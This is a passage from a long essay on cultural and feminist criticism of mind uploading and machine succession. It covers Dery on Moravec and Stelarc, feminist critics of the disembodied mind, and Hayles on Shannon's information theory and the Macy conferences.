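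### The artist who called the body obsolete

Dery grouped Moravec with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who thought that machines as smart as people would soon lead to much smarter ones. He added the Extropians, a circle around the magazine *Extropy* who hoped to defeat death and held libertarian views. His most surprising addition was Stelarc, an Australian performance artist who had suspended himself from hooks through his skin and worn a robotic third hand controlled with his abdominal and leg muscles.

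In *Prosthetics, Robotics and Remote Existence*, Stelarc (1990) declared in capital letters that "the body is obsolete". He gave engineering reasons, including that the body survives only weeks without food, days without water and minutes without oxygen. He added that it is not modular and that its immune system makes failed organs hard to replace. In *Enhanced Gesture / Obsolete Desire*, he wrote that it no longer made sense to see the body "as a site for the psyche or the social", and that an amplified body could attain "planetary escape velocity".

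Dery had good reason to compare Moravec and Stelarc, since both treat the body as equipment that has fallen behind the rest of technology. But Moravec wanted to move the mind out of the body, while Stelarc thought the present body inadequate and wanted a better one. Muri (2003), in *Of Shit and the Soul*, points out that Stelarc displays his own flesh whenever he performs the idea that the body is irrelevant.

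Critics also disagreed about how literally to take Stelarc. Goodall, in *Thinking the body aloud*, treats the slogan as part of a long experiment in talking, "a form of thinking aloud". Lovink thought the work was plainly about how people absorb technology and power, and asked Dery why he had psychoanalysed it. Dery answered that Stelarc rejected symbolic readings. Stelarc presented his performances as research and development for a new kind of human-machine hybrid, and claimed a scientific objectivity that ruled out political questions. Dery thought the idea of bodies and machines meeting outside politics was science fiction.

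So Dery took Stelarc's proposed upgrades literally and asked Richard Restak, a neuropsychiatrist at George Washington University, about them. Restak called Stelarc's fantasies "pathological" and grouped them with fantasies of world destruction and complete isolation. When Lovink picked out this remark, Dery replied that he had quoted Restak mainly to find out whether the upgrades were feasible, which no other critic had done as far as he knew, and that Restak rebutted them on technical and medical grounds. The medical rebuttal matters more than the diagnosis because it would hold even if Stelarc were sane. But it applies to modifying living bodies and has little bearing on Moravec's scenario, in which a surgeon replaces the living tissue with a program.

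### "A theology of the ejector seat"

Dery called the belief these people shared "a theology of the ejector seat". A pilot ejects when the aircraft can't be saved, leaving any passengers behind. Dery also called the belief "techno-eschatology", a doctrine of the end of the world in which technology takes the role of God. According to Lovink, Dery had in mind Moravec, Vinge and Eric Drexler, the popularizer of nanotechnology.

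Dery's most detailed example in the interview is Terence McKenna, a writer on psychedelic drugs. McKenna believed that hallucinogenic mushrooms gave rise to language in early humans, which Dery compares to the Fall. Dery also compares McKenna's visions to Saul's conversion on the road to Damascus, and his "transcendental object at the end of time" to the Book of Revelation. Dery is less patient with John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and internet campaigner, who believed that a planetary mind would "come alive" once as many people were online as there are neurons in a brain, which is about fifteen times the number of people then alive.

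Midgley and Noble had also found religious patterns in scientific prophecy. Dery's image draws attention to the people still in the aircraft.

Dery and others trace the contempt for the body in this theology to William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984). Its hero, Case, is a hacker who has lost the ability to connect his mind directly to cyberspace. In the passage Hollinger quotes, Gibson calls this loss "the Fall" and says that hackers like Case had affected "a certain relaxed contempt for the flesh" and thought of the body as "meat". Hollinger reviewed Dery together with Springer and Balsamo, who connect such fantasies with gender. She suggests that early cyberpunk fiction was devoted less to politics than to fantasies of power.

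Gibson, however, was describing a fictional clique's snobbery. His novel shows that readers could recognize the attitude by 1984, but it is weak evidence of what roboticists felt. Moravec's closest equivalent, his remark about "mere jelly", comes from his argument about personal identity.

### From leaving the body to leaving politics

Dery's political argument begins with the promise that people will be able to leave their bodies. Bodies tie people to a society because bodies go hungry, work for wages, breathe dirty air and go to prison. In Dery's words, "issues of power are anchored in the physical bodies of the governed". A person who expects to leave the body therefore also expects to leave history and society. Kirkus Reviews (1995) quotes his phrase for this promise, "a deliverance from human history and mortality".

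People who expect such a deliverance soon have less reason to repair what they will leave behind. Dery concludes that the vision is "a fatal seduction" that distracts people from the devastation of nature, the unravelling of society and the growing gap between a technocratic elite and minimum-wage workers. Earlier in the introduction, he calls it "a risky endgame" to trust that technology will arrive at the last minute and spare people from facing these problems.

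Ben Goertzel, an artificial intelligence researcher who had taught *Escape Velocity* at Rutgers University, described an exchange between Dery and Moravec to an Extropian mailing list. According to *Re: Extropianism in the media* (Goertzel, 1996), Dery asked what uploading would mean for the billions of people who did not even have computers. Moravec answered, in effect, that it was tough luck for them, and that a few billion people more or less made little difference because humans were becoming obsolete. Dery found this unconscionable. Goertzel was paraphrasing, and the answer he attributes to Moravec fits poorly with Moravec's plan to pay everyone a pension, though it is consistent with his refusal to mourn biological humanity.

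Dery also applied his argument to corporate power. He told Lovink that he took futurists as seriously as powerful people took them. He thought *Wired* magazine reassured well-paid office workers that they were still rebels, while its vision of markets free from government was reaching boardrooms and Washington. In his view, corporate lobbyists increasingly wrote policy, so it mattered who advised the corporations. As evidence of influence, he pointed to the lecture fees of the management writer Tom Peters and the technology enthusiast George Gilder.

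Those fees are evidence of interest in free-market futurism, not in uploading. A company director could pay to hear Gilder and lobby for weaker regulation without having heard of Moravec. The Extropians believed in both, which may be why Dery treated the two together, but his evidence that powerful people listened applies only to the free-market ideas.

### Was anyone distracted?

To support the distraction claim, Dery needed to find people who cared less about pollution or poverty after they took up the vision, or to compare believers with similar nonbelievers. His book was not designed to do either. The Australian information-technology consultant Clarke (1996), in *Roger Clarke's Book Review of 'Escape Velocity'*, found the main theme on only a dozen pages, at the beginning and end of the book. He thought the rest was separate essays that treated scattered outliers as a trend.

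Clarke also listed political questions that Dery raised and then dropped, such as how these technologies would affect poor elderly people in South Central Los Angeles. Clarke was irritated partly because he wanted a practical guide to the internet, which Dery never meant to write. But he was right about the evidence, because profiles of enthusiasts can record what they say about the future but cannot show what they would otherwise have cared about.

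Some enthusiasts did explicitly dismiss ecological concerns. *Silicon Valley's Bonfire of the Vainglorious*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, quotes the first issue of a magazine from the scene, which described the old future as growing soybeans and reading by oil lamps, and added, "It was boring!" Dery would have expected this. But people already bored by ecology may have gone looking for another future, in which case the vision did not distract them from anything.

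The hope of escaping death can also give people a selfish reason to care about the present. Max More, who co-founded *Extropy*, worked at Alcor, which freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. Its clients need somebody to keep topping up the liquid nitrogen for decades, so they have a strong interest in a society that does not collapse. They may not have acted on that interest, but a wish to escape death need not make people politically indifferent.

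The distraction claim also assumes that machine succession is unlikely or remote. If machines were going to displace humanity within forty years, discussing the prospect would be an urgent part of politics. Dery described posthumanism as a science-fictional notion, "at least for the moment", and preferred pointing out the clash between bright futures and a divided society to debating how likely those futures were. As a judgement about risk, his claim therefore depends heavily on a forecast that he did little to defend.

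Dery wanted "a progressive, pragmatic futurism" in place of the visions he criticized. When Lovink asked whether cyberculture needed a digital atheism, Dery replied that logic and "engaged, embodied politics" should be enough. He wanted people to discuss the promise of technology in "the noisy, dirty here and now", without trusting the market or a New Age blast-off to save them. He also rejected despair, accusing the theorist Arthur Kroker of turning real social and environmental problems into a giddy apocalypse that offered no way out.

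Dery left the programme vague. According to Kirkus Reviews, he favoured grassroots efforts to "retrofit" digital technology to expose social problems. But he told Lovink that symbolic resistance like Pauline's gives up ground in the wider culture, and that businesses absorb it alarmingly fast. He answered Gibson's line "the street finds its own uses for things" with "the strip mall finds its own uses for things, too". The computer scientist Ellen Spertus, who reviewed the book, found his plea for society to address its problems compelling but noted that he offered no solutions.

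### Mind without body

Dery also has a factual objection to uploading that does not depend on his politics. Near the end of the book, he writes that the dream of mind without body "runs aground on our profound ignorance of the nature of consciousness" and of how consciousness relates to embodiment.

Howard Rheingold's web feature *Escape Velocity* quotes the passage in which Dery imagines the operation has been done. Tiny machines have eaten away the grey matter and encoded it in computer memory, and the patient wakes to find that "an ineffable something had gotten lost in translation". Dery compares this patient to Gabe in Pat Cadigan's novel *Synners*, who roams through cyberspace and cannot remember what it feels like to have a body. Gabe wants to scream but has "nothing to scream with".

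If nobody knows how consciousness depends on the body, the patient has no good reason to trust Moravec's surgeon, but Dery also cannot know that the upload would lack anything. That ignorance is still enough to support his warning against relying on uploading.

Moravec had foreseen Gabe's problem and would have given uploaded people bodily sensation. Dery's other phrase for the dream, "software without hardware", also misdescribes Moravec's proposal, which was to run the mind on different hardware. The objection does not apply to replacement by robots, which need not be conscious.

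### Loathing or fear of death

Kirkus Reviews describes the rhetoric that Dery dissected as "full of body loathing", and Conomos reports in *Countering cyber desire* that critics such as Dery found in it "a vast unchecked contempt for the body and the material world". Moravec gave these critics some support, since The New Atlantis quotes him resenting what it calls "the tyranny of desire", which is a complaint about bodily life as well as about death.

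But some of the loathing in the book comes from people who were afraid of machines. Spertus notes that cyberpunk songs were often about "body loathing, social control, and the fear of being superseded by machines". The Japanese film *Tetsuo* is a horror story about a man turning into metal, and Dery called it "a maelstrom of body loathing" in a passage quoted on his web page for *Escape Velocity*. These works show that the subject disturbed artists, but they are weak evidence about people who looked forward to machine succession.

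Muri goes further, arguing that scholars and artists were the main source of talk about the disappearing body. She names Stelarc and the theorists Jean Baudrillard and Arthur Kroker, and notes that while they were announcing that the body had become superfluous, the number of human bodies on Earth rose from 4.5 billion in 1980 to 6.1 billion in 2000. These figures are closer to a joke than a refutation, since nobody had denied that bodies existed. Her point about the source of the talk is more serious, because Dery moved freely between art, theory and robotics and could easily attribute the feelings of performance artists to engineers.

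The Extropians do not fit the diagnosis well. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* recalls that *Extropy* often printed photographs of More, with his chiselled jaw and blond ponytail, looking like a superman. People who despise the body do not usually show it off, and More wanted to escape death. Theodore Roszak, in *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, similarly suggests that hope of "silicon immortality" may be the emotional subtext of the bolder claims for artificial intelligence. Spertus reports that Dery, too, counted fear of death among the causes of technopaganism.

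One way to separate the two motives is to ask whether someone would still want to upload if doctors could keep the body young forever. A person who mainly feared death might well choose to keep the body. Moravec probably would still upload, since he also wanted to keep up with the machines, and even a healthy brain would be too slow for that. He was impatient with the body's limits, but "hatred" is too strong a word for it.

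Dery felt the attraction himself. "Who hasn't dreamed of disembodied barrel rolls over the fractal geographies of cyberspace," he asked Lovink. He especially liked the critic O. B. Hardison's picture of a human mind gliding through deep space in a probe. But he was haunted by *The Silicon Man*, a novel by Moravec's interviewer Charles Platt, in which a man uploaded against his will realizes that he will never hold his wife and child again. Dery could enjoy the dream without hating his body, and so could the people he wrote about. His political argument doesn't depend on such hatred, because someone who is fond of their body but expects to replace it in thirty years has the same excuse for ignoring a polluted river as someone who hates theirs.

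## Machine succession as a masculine fantasy: the feminist critics

Dery asked what people stop noticing when they hope to leave their bodies, and feminist critics asked who looks after those bodies in the meantime. They often called the vision a masculine fantasy, a label that covered three separate claims. The first is that the mind freed from its body is an old male ideal, which leaves bodily life and care to women. The second is that "mind children" are offspring that men make without mothers. The third is that only people whose bodies pass for normal can imagine having none. These claims need different evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

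### Who looks after the body

Allucquère Rosanne Stone, a theorist of virtual communities, made the claim about care most briefly in a 1991 essay, reprinted in *Cybersexualities* (Wolmark, 1999). Stone had studied the people who built virtual worlds, many of whom expected to be able to forget about the body soon. She called forgetting the body "an old Cartesian trick" and said it depended on the labour of other people, "usually women and minorities". Her charge is about the people who do that labour now, while others draw up the plans, so it would still apply if Moravec answered that robots will one day do the work.

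The philosopher Genevieve Lloyd had already traced the history of the ideal in *The Man of Reason* (1984). She argued that from ancient Greece onwards, philosophers described reason as something a person reaches by leaving behind the body, the passions and the household, all of which they associated with women. Descartes thought women could follow his method as well as men, but it required long stretches of undisturbed thought, which few women running a household had.

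Alison Adam, a British computing lecturer, looked in software for the ideal that Lloyd found in philosophy books. Hayles had found questions of gender in the Turing test, the founding thought experiment of artificial intelligence. Adam's *Artificial Knowing* (1998) examined two of the most ambitious AI programs of the time, Cyc and Soar. The builders of Cyc, led by Douglas Lenat in Texas, were typing in the common-sense facts that encyclopedias leave out because everyone knows them. Adam asked who "everyone" was. For facts that people might dispute, the builders had set up a default point of view called "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe", and the builders were a small group of American professionals. Soar grew out of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's studies of problem solving, in which a few college students, probably mostly young white men, worked on puzzles in logic and arithmetic.

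Adam concluded that both teams had mistaken one kind of person for people in general. They had also treated knowledge as a set of statements or rules, which left out the practical skill of feeding a baby or nursing a sick parent. This is better evidence than Lloyd's because it concerns choices that engineers made. But it supports a narrower claim, since Cyc's builders were not hoping to leave their bodies. Moravec, who did hope to leave his, had also found reasoning programs too narrow, but for reasons unrelated to women.

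The separation of mind from body also has a feminist history. In 1673 François Poulain de la Barre, a follower of Descartes, argued that the mind has no sex and that women were therefore fit for every profession. If mind and body are separate, a woman's body is no evidence about her intellect. The ideal of a disembodied mind is therefore not reliably masculine. Stone's point about labour still holds, because Poulain's learned women would also have needed someone to cook for them.

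Nearly all the prophets of machine succession were men, but so were nearly all roboticists in the 1980s, so their sex proves little by itself. A fairer test would compare men and women with similar access to computers. The closest to this is a group of classroom studies that the Australian theorist Zoe Sofia cites in a 1992 essay, also in Wolmark's anthology. They found that more boys enjoyed playing with the computer for its own sake, while more girls used it for a purpose, such as producing a neat essay. The MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle thought girls were being defensive when they called the computer "just a tool". Sofia thought the girls were right to insist that a virtual object is different from a physical one. The studies fit the idea that boys lose themselves in machines more readily, but enjoying a computer game is very different from wanting to become a program.

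### Offspring without mothers

Sofia wrote mainly about myth. Zeus swallowed the pregnant goddess Metis, and their daughter Athena later sprang fully armed from his head. Sofia saw the same story in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, where an astronaut disconnects the computer HAL from inside its red, womb-like brain. An early version of the screenplay called the computer Athena. Sofia used the term "Jupiter Space", after a phrase from the film, for stories in which a masculine brain acts as a womb and machines are its children.

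Sofia explained the pattern with the psychoanalyst Melanie Klein's theory that boys envy their mothers' fertility, and that men later make substitutes for it in their inventions. She also quoted the anthropologist Géza Róheim, who wrote in 1943 that people who had lost everything else would still have their tools, "these children of their minds to love". The phrase resembles the title of *Mind Children*, published forty-five years later.

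David Noble gave the same claim a religious history in "A Masculine Millennium", the appendix to *The Religion of Technology*. According to Trotter, Noble argued that the Christian inventors who hoped to undo the Fall saw women as an obstacle, because Eve had caused it and had never shared Adam's perfection. Some of these Christians expected the female sex to disappear at the Resurrection. Women had once been well represented in the useful arts, but men pushed them out from Carolingian times onwards. Noble saw cloning as the latest attempt to make reproduction "a chaste male affair".

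Cloning is a poor example because, as Trotter points out, women could equally use it to reproduce without men. Dolly the sheep, the first famous case, was produced without a ram. One ewe supplied the cell, another the egg and a third the womb. Scientists announced her birth in the year Noble's book came out. Noble's history of women's exclusion is sounder, but it explains why few women became engineers better than it explains what the engineers wanted.

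Klein's theory is hard to test, since a psychoanalyst can always say that a man who shows no envy has repressed it. The comparison between works and children also predates modern engineers. In Plato's *Symposium* a woman, Diotima, says that anyone would rather have Homer's poems for offspring than human children. At least one prominent feminist, Shulamith Firestone, also wanted birth without mothers. She argued in *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970) that pregnancy lay at the root of women's subordination and that artificial reproduction should free them from it.

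A simpler criticism, which doesn't depend on a theory of envy, is that Moravec asked his readers to feel about robots as parents feel about children but left out nearly everything parents do. People come to want their children to outdo them partly through years of feeding them, worrying about them and getting up in the night. A roboticist may grow attached to a robot after spending ten years teaching it to cross a room, but the rest of humanity, whom Moravec also called its parents, would have done none of that work.

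### Bodies that pass for normal

Balsamo's *Technologies of the Gendered Body* bases its claim about privilege on how doctors, advertisers and employers have treated bodies. They have treated women's bodies as something to examine and correct, and the male body as the standard, or, in Hollinger's summary of Balsamo's view, "some kind of corporeal default setting". A man can therefore forget that he has a body more easily than a woman can.

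To test the promise that technology would loosen the hold of gender, Balsamo looked at how people used technology. When women bodybuilders developed muscles as large as many men's, judges and commentators complained that they no longer looked like women. Cosmetic surgeons could alter a face in many ways but mostly altered women's faces towards one narrow standard of beauty. She also examined the monitoring of pregnant women. In each case, people used new techniques to enforce existing gender distinctions. These are documented practices, so they are better evidence than films, although none of the people involved was trying to live without a body.

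For that she turned to virtual reality, which uses a headset and gloves to put its user inside a computer-generated scene. Balsamo thought it "not a coincidence" that virtual reality emerged in the 1980s, when AIDS had made bodies seem newly vulnerable to infection and feminists, antiracists and disability activists were attacking the idea that one kind of body stands for everybody. Virtual reality offered an escape from both pressures in what Balsamo called "a body-free universe".

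The dates support this only weakly. Work on virtual reality goes back to the late 1960s, and Sofia says it was developed because armed forces found it cheaper to let trainee pilots crash simulated aircraft than real ones. Bodily fear may still explain why the public became so excited about it twenty years later. Casilli (2010), in *A History of Virulence*, connects talk of computer viruses in the 1980s with moral panic about infection, but his history also covers AIDS activists. Fear of the disease led some people to organize on behalf of sick bodies. Stone, too, wrote that no virtual body would "slow the death of a cyberpunk with AIDS".

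The enthusiasts were not always trying to escape their bodies, either. In the summer of 1989 the *Whole Earth Review* ran a forum on the question "Is the body obsolete?" According to Whole Earth Redux's *Corporate Corporeal*, the editors Kevin Kelly and Stewart Brand tried on headsets for the same issue and were astonished by the sight of their own computer-drawn fingers: "Have you ever really, REALLY, looked at your own hand!!?"

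Balsamo's best illustration is Pat Cadigan's cyberpunk novel *Synners*, which she read as starting from the assumption that every body has a sex and a race. A man called Visual Mark abandons his body for the network, while two women, Gina and Sam, stay in theirs and deal with the consequences. The novel shows that Cadigan had noticed the pattern too, but it is weak evidence for the pattern itself because she chose what her characters do.

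Women who used the early networks disagreed about whether they could leave gender behind. The artist Hershman Leeson (1994), in *Romancing the Anti-body*, found that an online mask hides the body, which frees people to speak. Franck (1995), in *When I Enter Virtual Reality, What Body Will I Leave Behind?*, thought cyberspace gave men some extra room to play with gender but gave women no way to avoid it. Hershman Leeson's experience counts against the claim that only privileged people can imagine shedding their bodies, since people whose bodies attract unwanted attention have an obvious reason to imagine it. Franck's complaint supports the weaker claim that such people are less likely to get what they imagine.

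### Why film cyborgs have muscles

Claudia Springer's *Electronic Eros* (1996) starts from the puzzle that people who looked forward to losing the body kept describing the loss as sexual pleasure. In a 1991 essay in Wolmark's anthology, she discusses the comic book *Cyberpunk*, whose hero, Topo, says that he wants to leave his "meat" behind and become pure consciousness. Once inside the computer, he gives himself a steel body with broad shoulders and wrestles a woman who is part rose. Springer observed that the comic blurs the distinction between human and machine but strengthens the distinction between male and female.

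Wegener (1997), in a review also titled *Electronic Eros*, reports that in her opening chapter, "Deleting the Body", Springer found little difference between scientific writing on artificial intelligence and science fiction about it. Like Balsamo, Springer argued that both were responses to a fear for the body, and the threats she listed included AIDS, cancer, nuclear war, overpopulation and environmental disaster. She ended the chapter by suggesting that it might be too late to refuse, since "we are all already jacked in". Wegener objected that this treats a cultural change as inevitable. Midgley had made a similar objection to the prophets.

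Moravec does not fit the pattern Springer found in comics. In a 1989 interview with *Omni* that she quotes, he said that minds in computers would have no gender, except perhaps "for some theatrical reason", such as a costume party. Springer remarked that popular culture had not caught up with him. Balsamo's readers might answer that gender seems like a costume mainly to people whom it has never much disadvantaged.

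Springer's best-known chapter is about the cyborgs of *The Terminator* and *RoboCop*. Film-makers showed advanced technology as enormous armoured men, even though computers are small, quiet and sealed, and people use them sitting still. Springer explained this using Klaus Theweleit's study of the Freikorps, the right-wing German paramilitaries who fought after the First World War. In Theweleit's account, these men had such a weak sense of self that they feared dissolving, above all into women. They imagined their bodies as armour and found release in killing. Springer saw the same psychology in the film cyborg, and concluded that "patriarchy is more willing to dispense with human life than with male superiority".

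The chapter explains the appeal of Arnold Schwarzenegger to audiences better than it explains why anyone would want to be uploaded. The Terminator is the villain, sent to kill a woman before she can bear the son who will save humanity, so the film presents machine succession as a nightmare. A man who hardens his body into armour is also doing the opposite of what Moravec proposed, which was to leave the body behind.

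Some of Springer's own examples don't fit her scheme, in which heavy machinery is masculine and electronics are feminine. In *Demon Seed* an artificial intelligence with no body is plainly male, and it rapes its inventor's wife in order to have a child. In *Eve of Destruction* the unstoppable cyborg is a woman with a nuclear bomb inside her. Wegener thought that Springer relied too much on rigid pairs of opposites and too easily assumed that whatever is "feminine" must also be feminist. But she valued the book for showing that people who imagine minds without bodies keep reintroducing the body. Springer discusses a novel, *Lady El*, in which a dead woman's brain runs on a computer and still has a sex, a race and sexual desires.

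### An answer from a woman with a prosthesis

Springer opens her book with a quarrel over J. G. Ballard's *Crash*, a novel whose characters find car accidents arousing. In 1991 the French theorist Jean Baudrillard published an admiring essay about it in *Science Fiction Studies* that treated the characters' wounds as new sexual openings in a body that had merged with technology. Vivian Sobchack, an American film scholar, replied in the same issue while recovering from cancer surgery on her thigh. She wished Baudrillard a car crash or two because she thought a little pain would bring him back to his senses.

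Surgeons later amputated her left leg above the knee. In a 1995 essay, "Beating the Meat/Surviving the Text", she described learning to walk on a prosthesis and denied that this had made her a cyborg. She said Baudrillard thought of the body only as an object to look at, not as something a person lives in and feels. Her artificial leg worked because a living body had made it part of itself, and it had not made her want to escape the rest of her flesh. Wegener quotes her warning that if we lose this inner sense of our bodies, we "will objectify ourselves to death".

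Sobchack had been worrying for some time about what she called "Getting Rid of the Meat". Kirby (1997) quotes the phrase in *Reality Bytes* from Sobchack's 1993 essay on the magazine *Mondo 2000*. In her book *Carnal Thoughts*, Sobchack extended the argument, holding that even abstract thought draws on bodily sense.

Sobchack's reply works well against people who find artificial limbs glamorous, but it is less decisive against Moravec, whose surgeon also replaces one part at a time. He could say that her leg is an early step, and that a person who can incorporate one artificial part may be able to incorporate the next. Her experience of living with one replaced part cannot settle what would happen if nothing of the original body remained. The moral half of her argument, that people who forget what an injury feels like become worse judges of what machines may do to others, does not depend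 on that question.

### The cyborg and the goddess

Feminists disagreed more sharply about what should replace the vision. In *A Cyborg Manifesto*, Haraway (1985) claimed the cyborg, a hybrid of organism and machine, for socialist feminism. She acknowledged that it came from military research, but argued that illegitimate children are often unfaithful to their origins and that "their fathers, after all, are inessential". Some feminists of the time responded to male technology by celebrating women's closeness to nature. Haraway thought this accepted the old association of women with nature and men with mind. Her cyborg has no Eden to return to and does not expect to be saved, so it does not support Moravec's vision either. She ends the essay by saying she would rather be a cyborg than a goddess.

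Halberstam (1991), in *Automating Gender*, similarly welcomed the female cyborg as a figure who could break the supposed tie between woman and nature. Haraway also wrote about the women who assembled microchips in factories in Asia and California. Their work relied on their fingers and eyesight, so the electronics industry had not freed them from their bodies.

Wolmark admired the essay but accepted the criticism that it leaned towards technological determinism and was too general in its politics. Its central image was also easy to borrow. In 2006 Haraway told Nicholas Gane in an interview that she had stopped using the word "posthuman" because enthusiasts for technological enhancement had taken it over.

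Sadie Plant, a British cultural theorist, went much further in welcoming the machines. She argued in *Zeros + Ones* (1997) that men had treated both women and machines as tools. She traced computing back to weaving, which she saw as women's work, through Ada Lovelace's writing on Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine and the punched cards of the Jacquard loom. Women later operated the telephone exchanges and typewriters and did the calculations by hand. Plant expected men to lose control of machines and women together as networks grew more complex and began to organize themselves.

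Plant's book comes closer than any other feminist work of the decade to welcoming machine succession, though in it men, rather than humanity, lose their mastery. Adam complained that Plant left women with nothing to do politically, since the networks would do it for them. Plant bases the alliance between women and machines on a shared history of being used, but it is unclear why that history should make machines that had escaped from men any kinder to women. The media theorist Morse (1997) also hoped to reshape electronic culture, but wanted people to do the work, and imagined a technology that was "abject and mortal".

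### Women who wanted to leave

The most common charge against these critics is essentialism, the belief that all men or all women share a fixed nature. Dery made it in his interview with Lovink while defending the robot battles of Survival Research Laboratories, which one feminist critic had attributed to "repressed male sexuality". The idea that a taste for destruction is male annoyed him. He was not discussing uploading, however, and he had quoted feminist writers on the body with approval.

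The more careful critics had anticipated the charge. Sofia distinguished women from femininity, which she treated as a cultural pattern. Stone blamed the lure of cyberspace on "the adolescent male within humans of both sexes". On this view "masculine" describes an ideal that anyone can adopt, so a woman who wants to be uploaded is not a counterexample. But this defence also prevents the critics from citing men's enthusiasm as evidence for their claim, since they don't count women's enthusiasm as evidence against it.

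Women also took up the cause. The American designer Natasha Vita-More wrote a transhumanist manifesto in 1983 and in 1997 presented Primo Posthuman, a plan for an improved human body with replaceable parts. Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur and a trans woman, argued in *From Transgender to Transhuman* (2011) that people who accept that anatomy does not determine someone's sex should also accept that a person need not be made of flesh. Her argument leads towards Moravec's pattern identity, but she came to it after living in a body that was a problem for her rather than a privilege. Her example seriously weakens the claim that only people with unmarked bodies dream of leaving them.

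However, people can want a different body without wanting to live without one. Vita-More designed a body, and most people who change sex want to live in the body that results. Stone, a trans woman, insisted that "life is lived through bodies". Experience of a difficult body leads people to opposite conclusions about uploading. Sofia allowed that virtual movement might satisfy people who cannot move easily, while Sobchack, who had more reason than most to resent her body, did not want to give it up.

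Recent feminist criticism has returned to the body that stays behind. Joshua (2026), in *We May as Well Be Robots. . . Right?*, examines two 2009 films, *Avatar* and *Surrogates*, whose white male heroes operate artificial or alien bodies by thought. She finds that neither film-maker quite knows what to do with the passive human body lying in the machine. The hero of *Avatar*, a paraplegic ex-marine, becomes so absorbed in his second body that he neglects the first, and a woman scientist has to make him eat.

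## How information was separated from the body: Hayles

The feminist critics explained why some people might want to leave the body behind, while N. Katherine Hayles, who had degrees in chemistry and English, wanted to know how scientists had come to think it possible. In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles (1999) recalls enjoying Moravec's *Mind Children* until she reached the robot surgeon, "a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare". She asked how someone as obviously intelligent as Moravec could believe that mind could be separated from body. Even if it could, she did not see how consciousness could stay the same in an entirely different medium.

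She then found the same belief elsewhere. In the 1950s the mathematician Norbert Wiener thought it was theoretically possible to telegraph a human being, which is roughly how the crew of *Star Trek* travel. Many molecular biologists described genes as information that the body merely expresses. After six years of research in archives and laboratories, Hayles concluded that engineers had separated information from matter for a good practical reason, and that other people had then mistaken this simplification for a discovery about the world.

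### What Shannon measured

The engineer was Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who published a mathematical theory of communication in 1948. A telephone company has to carry whatever its customers say, so Shannon needed a measure that would work for any message. He measured how much uncertainty a message removes, on average, for a given set of possible messages. If $p_i$ is the probability of each message, the amount of information is

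$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the unit is the bit. Suppose someone asks "Is it raining?" when yes and no are equally likely. Each answer has a probability of one half, and the logarithm of one half to base 2 is −1, so

$$H = -\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times -1\right) - \left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times -1\right) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

Now suppose a man rings a hospital after a car crash and asks whether his wife is alive. If yes and no are again equally likely, the calculation is the same and the answer carries one bit. The formula contains only probabilities, so what the answer means to him doesn't affect the result.

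Changing the odds changes the number of bits, but the measure still leaves out meaning. If 99 in 100 such patients survive, the answer carries only about 0.08 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The rare "no" would carry 6.6 bits, the same as news of the cancellation of a train that runs 99 days in 100.

Hayles explains how information is measured through the example of a bookmaker who thinks the police have tapped his telephone, so he has a client identify a horse by answering yes-or-no questions. Five questions, each halving the field, are enough to pick one horse from 32, so the choice carries five bits. To show what this measure leaves out, she imagines saying "It's raining" to someone in a windowless office and to someone standing beside her in a downpour. The first person learns something, while the second suspects a joke. Shannon and Wiener left out meaning because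 they wanted a value that would not change with the listener's situation, a decision Hayles calls "appropriate and sensible".

The measure depends on context more than Hayles suggests, because somebody has to decide which messages are possible and how likely each one is. Engineers usually take these probabilities from the statistics of the source, without considering what a particular listener already knows. But Hayles is right that a quantity which can be the same for news of a death and news of a cancelled train does not measure what is in a person's mind.

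### The Macy conferences

Cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines, took shape at the Macy conferences. The Josiah Macy Foundation sponsored ten of these meetings between 1946 and 1953, and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them. Shannon, Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann, and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson took part. Hayles searched the transcripts and letters for moments when somebody objected to an abstraction that later researchers took for granted.

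Donald MacKay, a British researcher, objected to leaving out meaning. He accepted Shannon's kind of information, which comes from selecting one message out of a set, but added a second kind that tells the receiver how to interpret the message. For example, someone whose joke has fallen flat supplies this second kind by explaining, "That's a joke." MacKay proposed to measure it by the change it produced in the receiver's mind, so "It's raining" would have a different value in the windowless office than beside a window. Nobody at the time could measure such a change, but engineers could calculate with probabilities, and Shannon's definition became the standard in the United States. Hayles thinks this outcome was neither arbitrary nor inevitable.

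Shannon was careful about the limits of his theory. When the psychologist Alex Bavelas presented work on communication in groups, Shannon told him he did not see "too close a connection" between that work and information as engineers used the word. John Stroud, of the US Naval Electronic Laboratory, reminded the others that Shannon had made arbitrary choices at the start, and that it was "rather dangerous at times to generalize". But the participants came from many fields and often understood one another's technical terms as metaphors. Bateson used "information" to talk about initiation rituals.

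McCulloch's model of the nerve cell, which he developed with the mathematician Walter Pitts, applied the idea to the brain. In the model, a neuron receives signals that excite or inhibit it, and it fires when the excitation exceeds the inhibition by a set threshold. If neuron C fires only when A and B both do, its firing stands for the statement "A and B". If either is enough, it stands for "A or B". Pitts proved that a net of these neurons could calculate anything that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealized computer, could. McCulloch concluded that brains "compute thought the way electronic computers calculate numbers".

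In a 1947 letter to McCulloch, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber objected that a robot might learn to do many of the things a nervous system does, but by different methods. McCulloch replied that his theory was so general that "every circuit built by God or man must exemplify it in some form", and that colleagues had recognized two of his circuits for robots as accurate pictures of parts of the human cortex. Hayles observes that the second answer depends on the mechanism, which the first ignores. She adds that Pitts had proved his theorem about simplified neurons, so it applies to real ones only as far as the simplification does.

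McCulloch never forgot the body, however, and Hayles admires him for insisting that a signal was "a proposition embodied in a physical process". In her view, the person at the conferences who best understood this was Janet Freed, the assistant who typed up the recordings. Freed knew how much work it took to turn the men's talk into books, because she had strained to catch unfamiliar words on noisy tapes and then apologized for the "many, many blank spaces". Hayles makes the same argument here as Stone did about the virtual worlds, that people can forget the material side of their work when somebody else takes care of it.

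### Backhand and forehand

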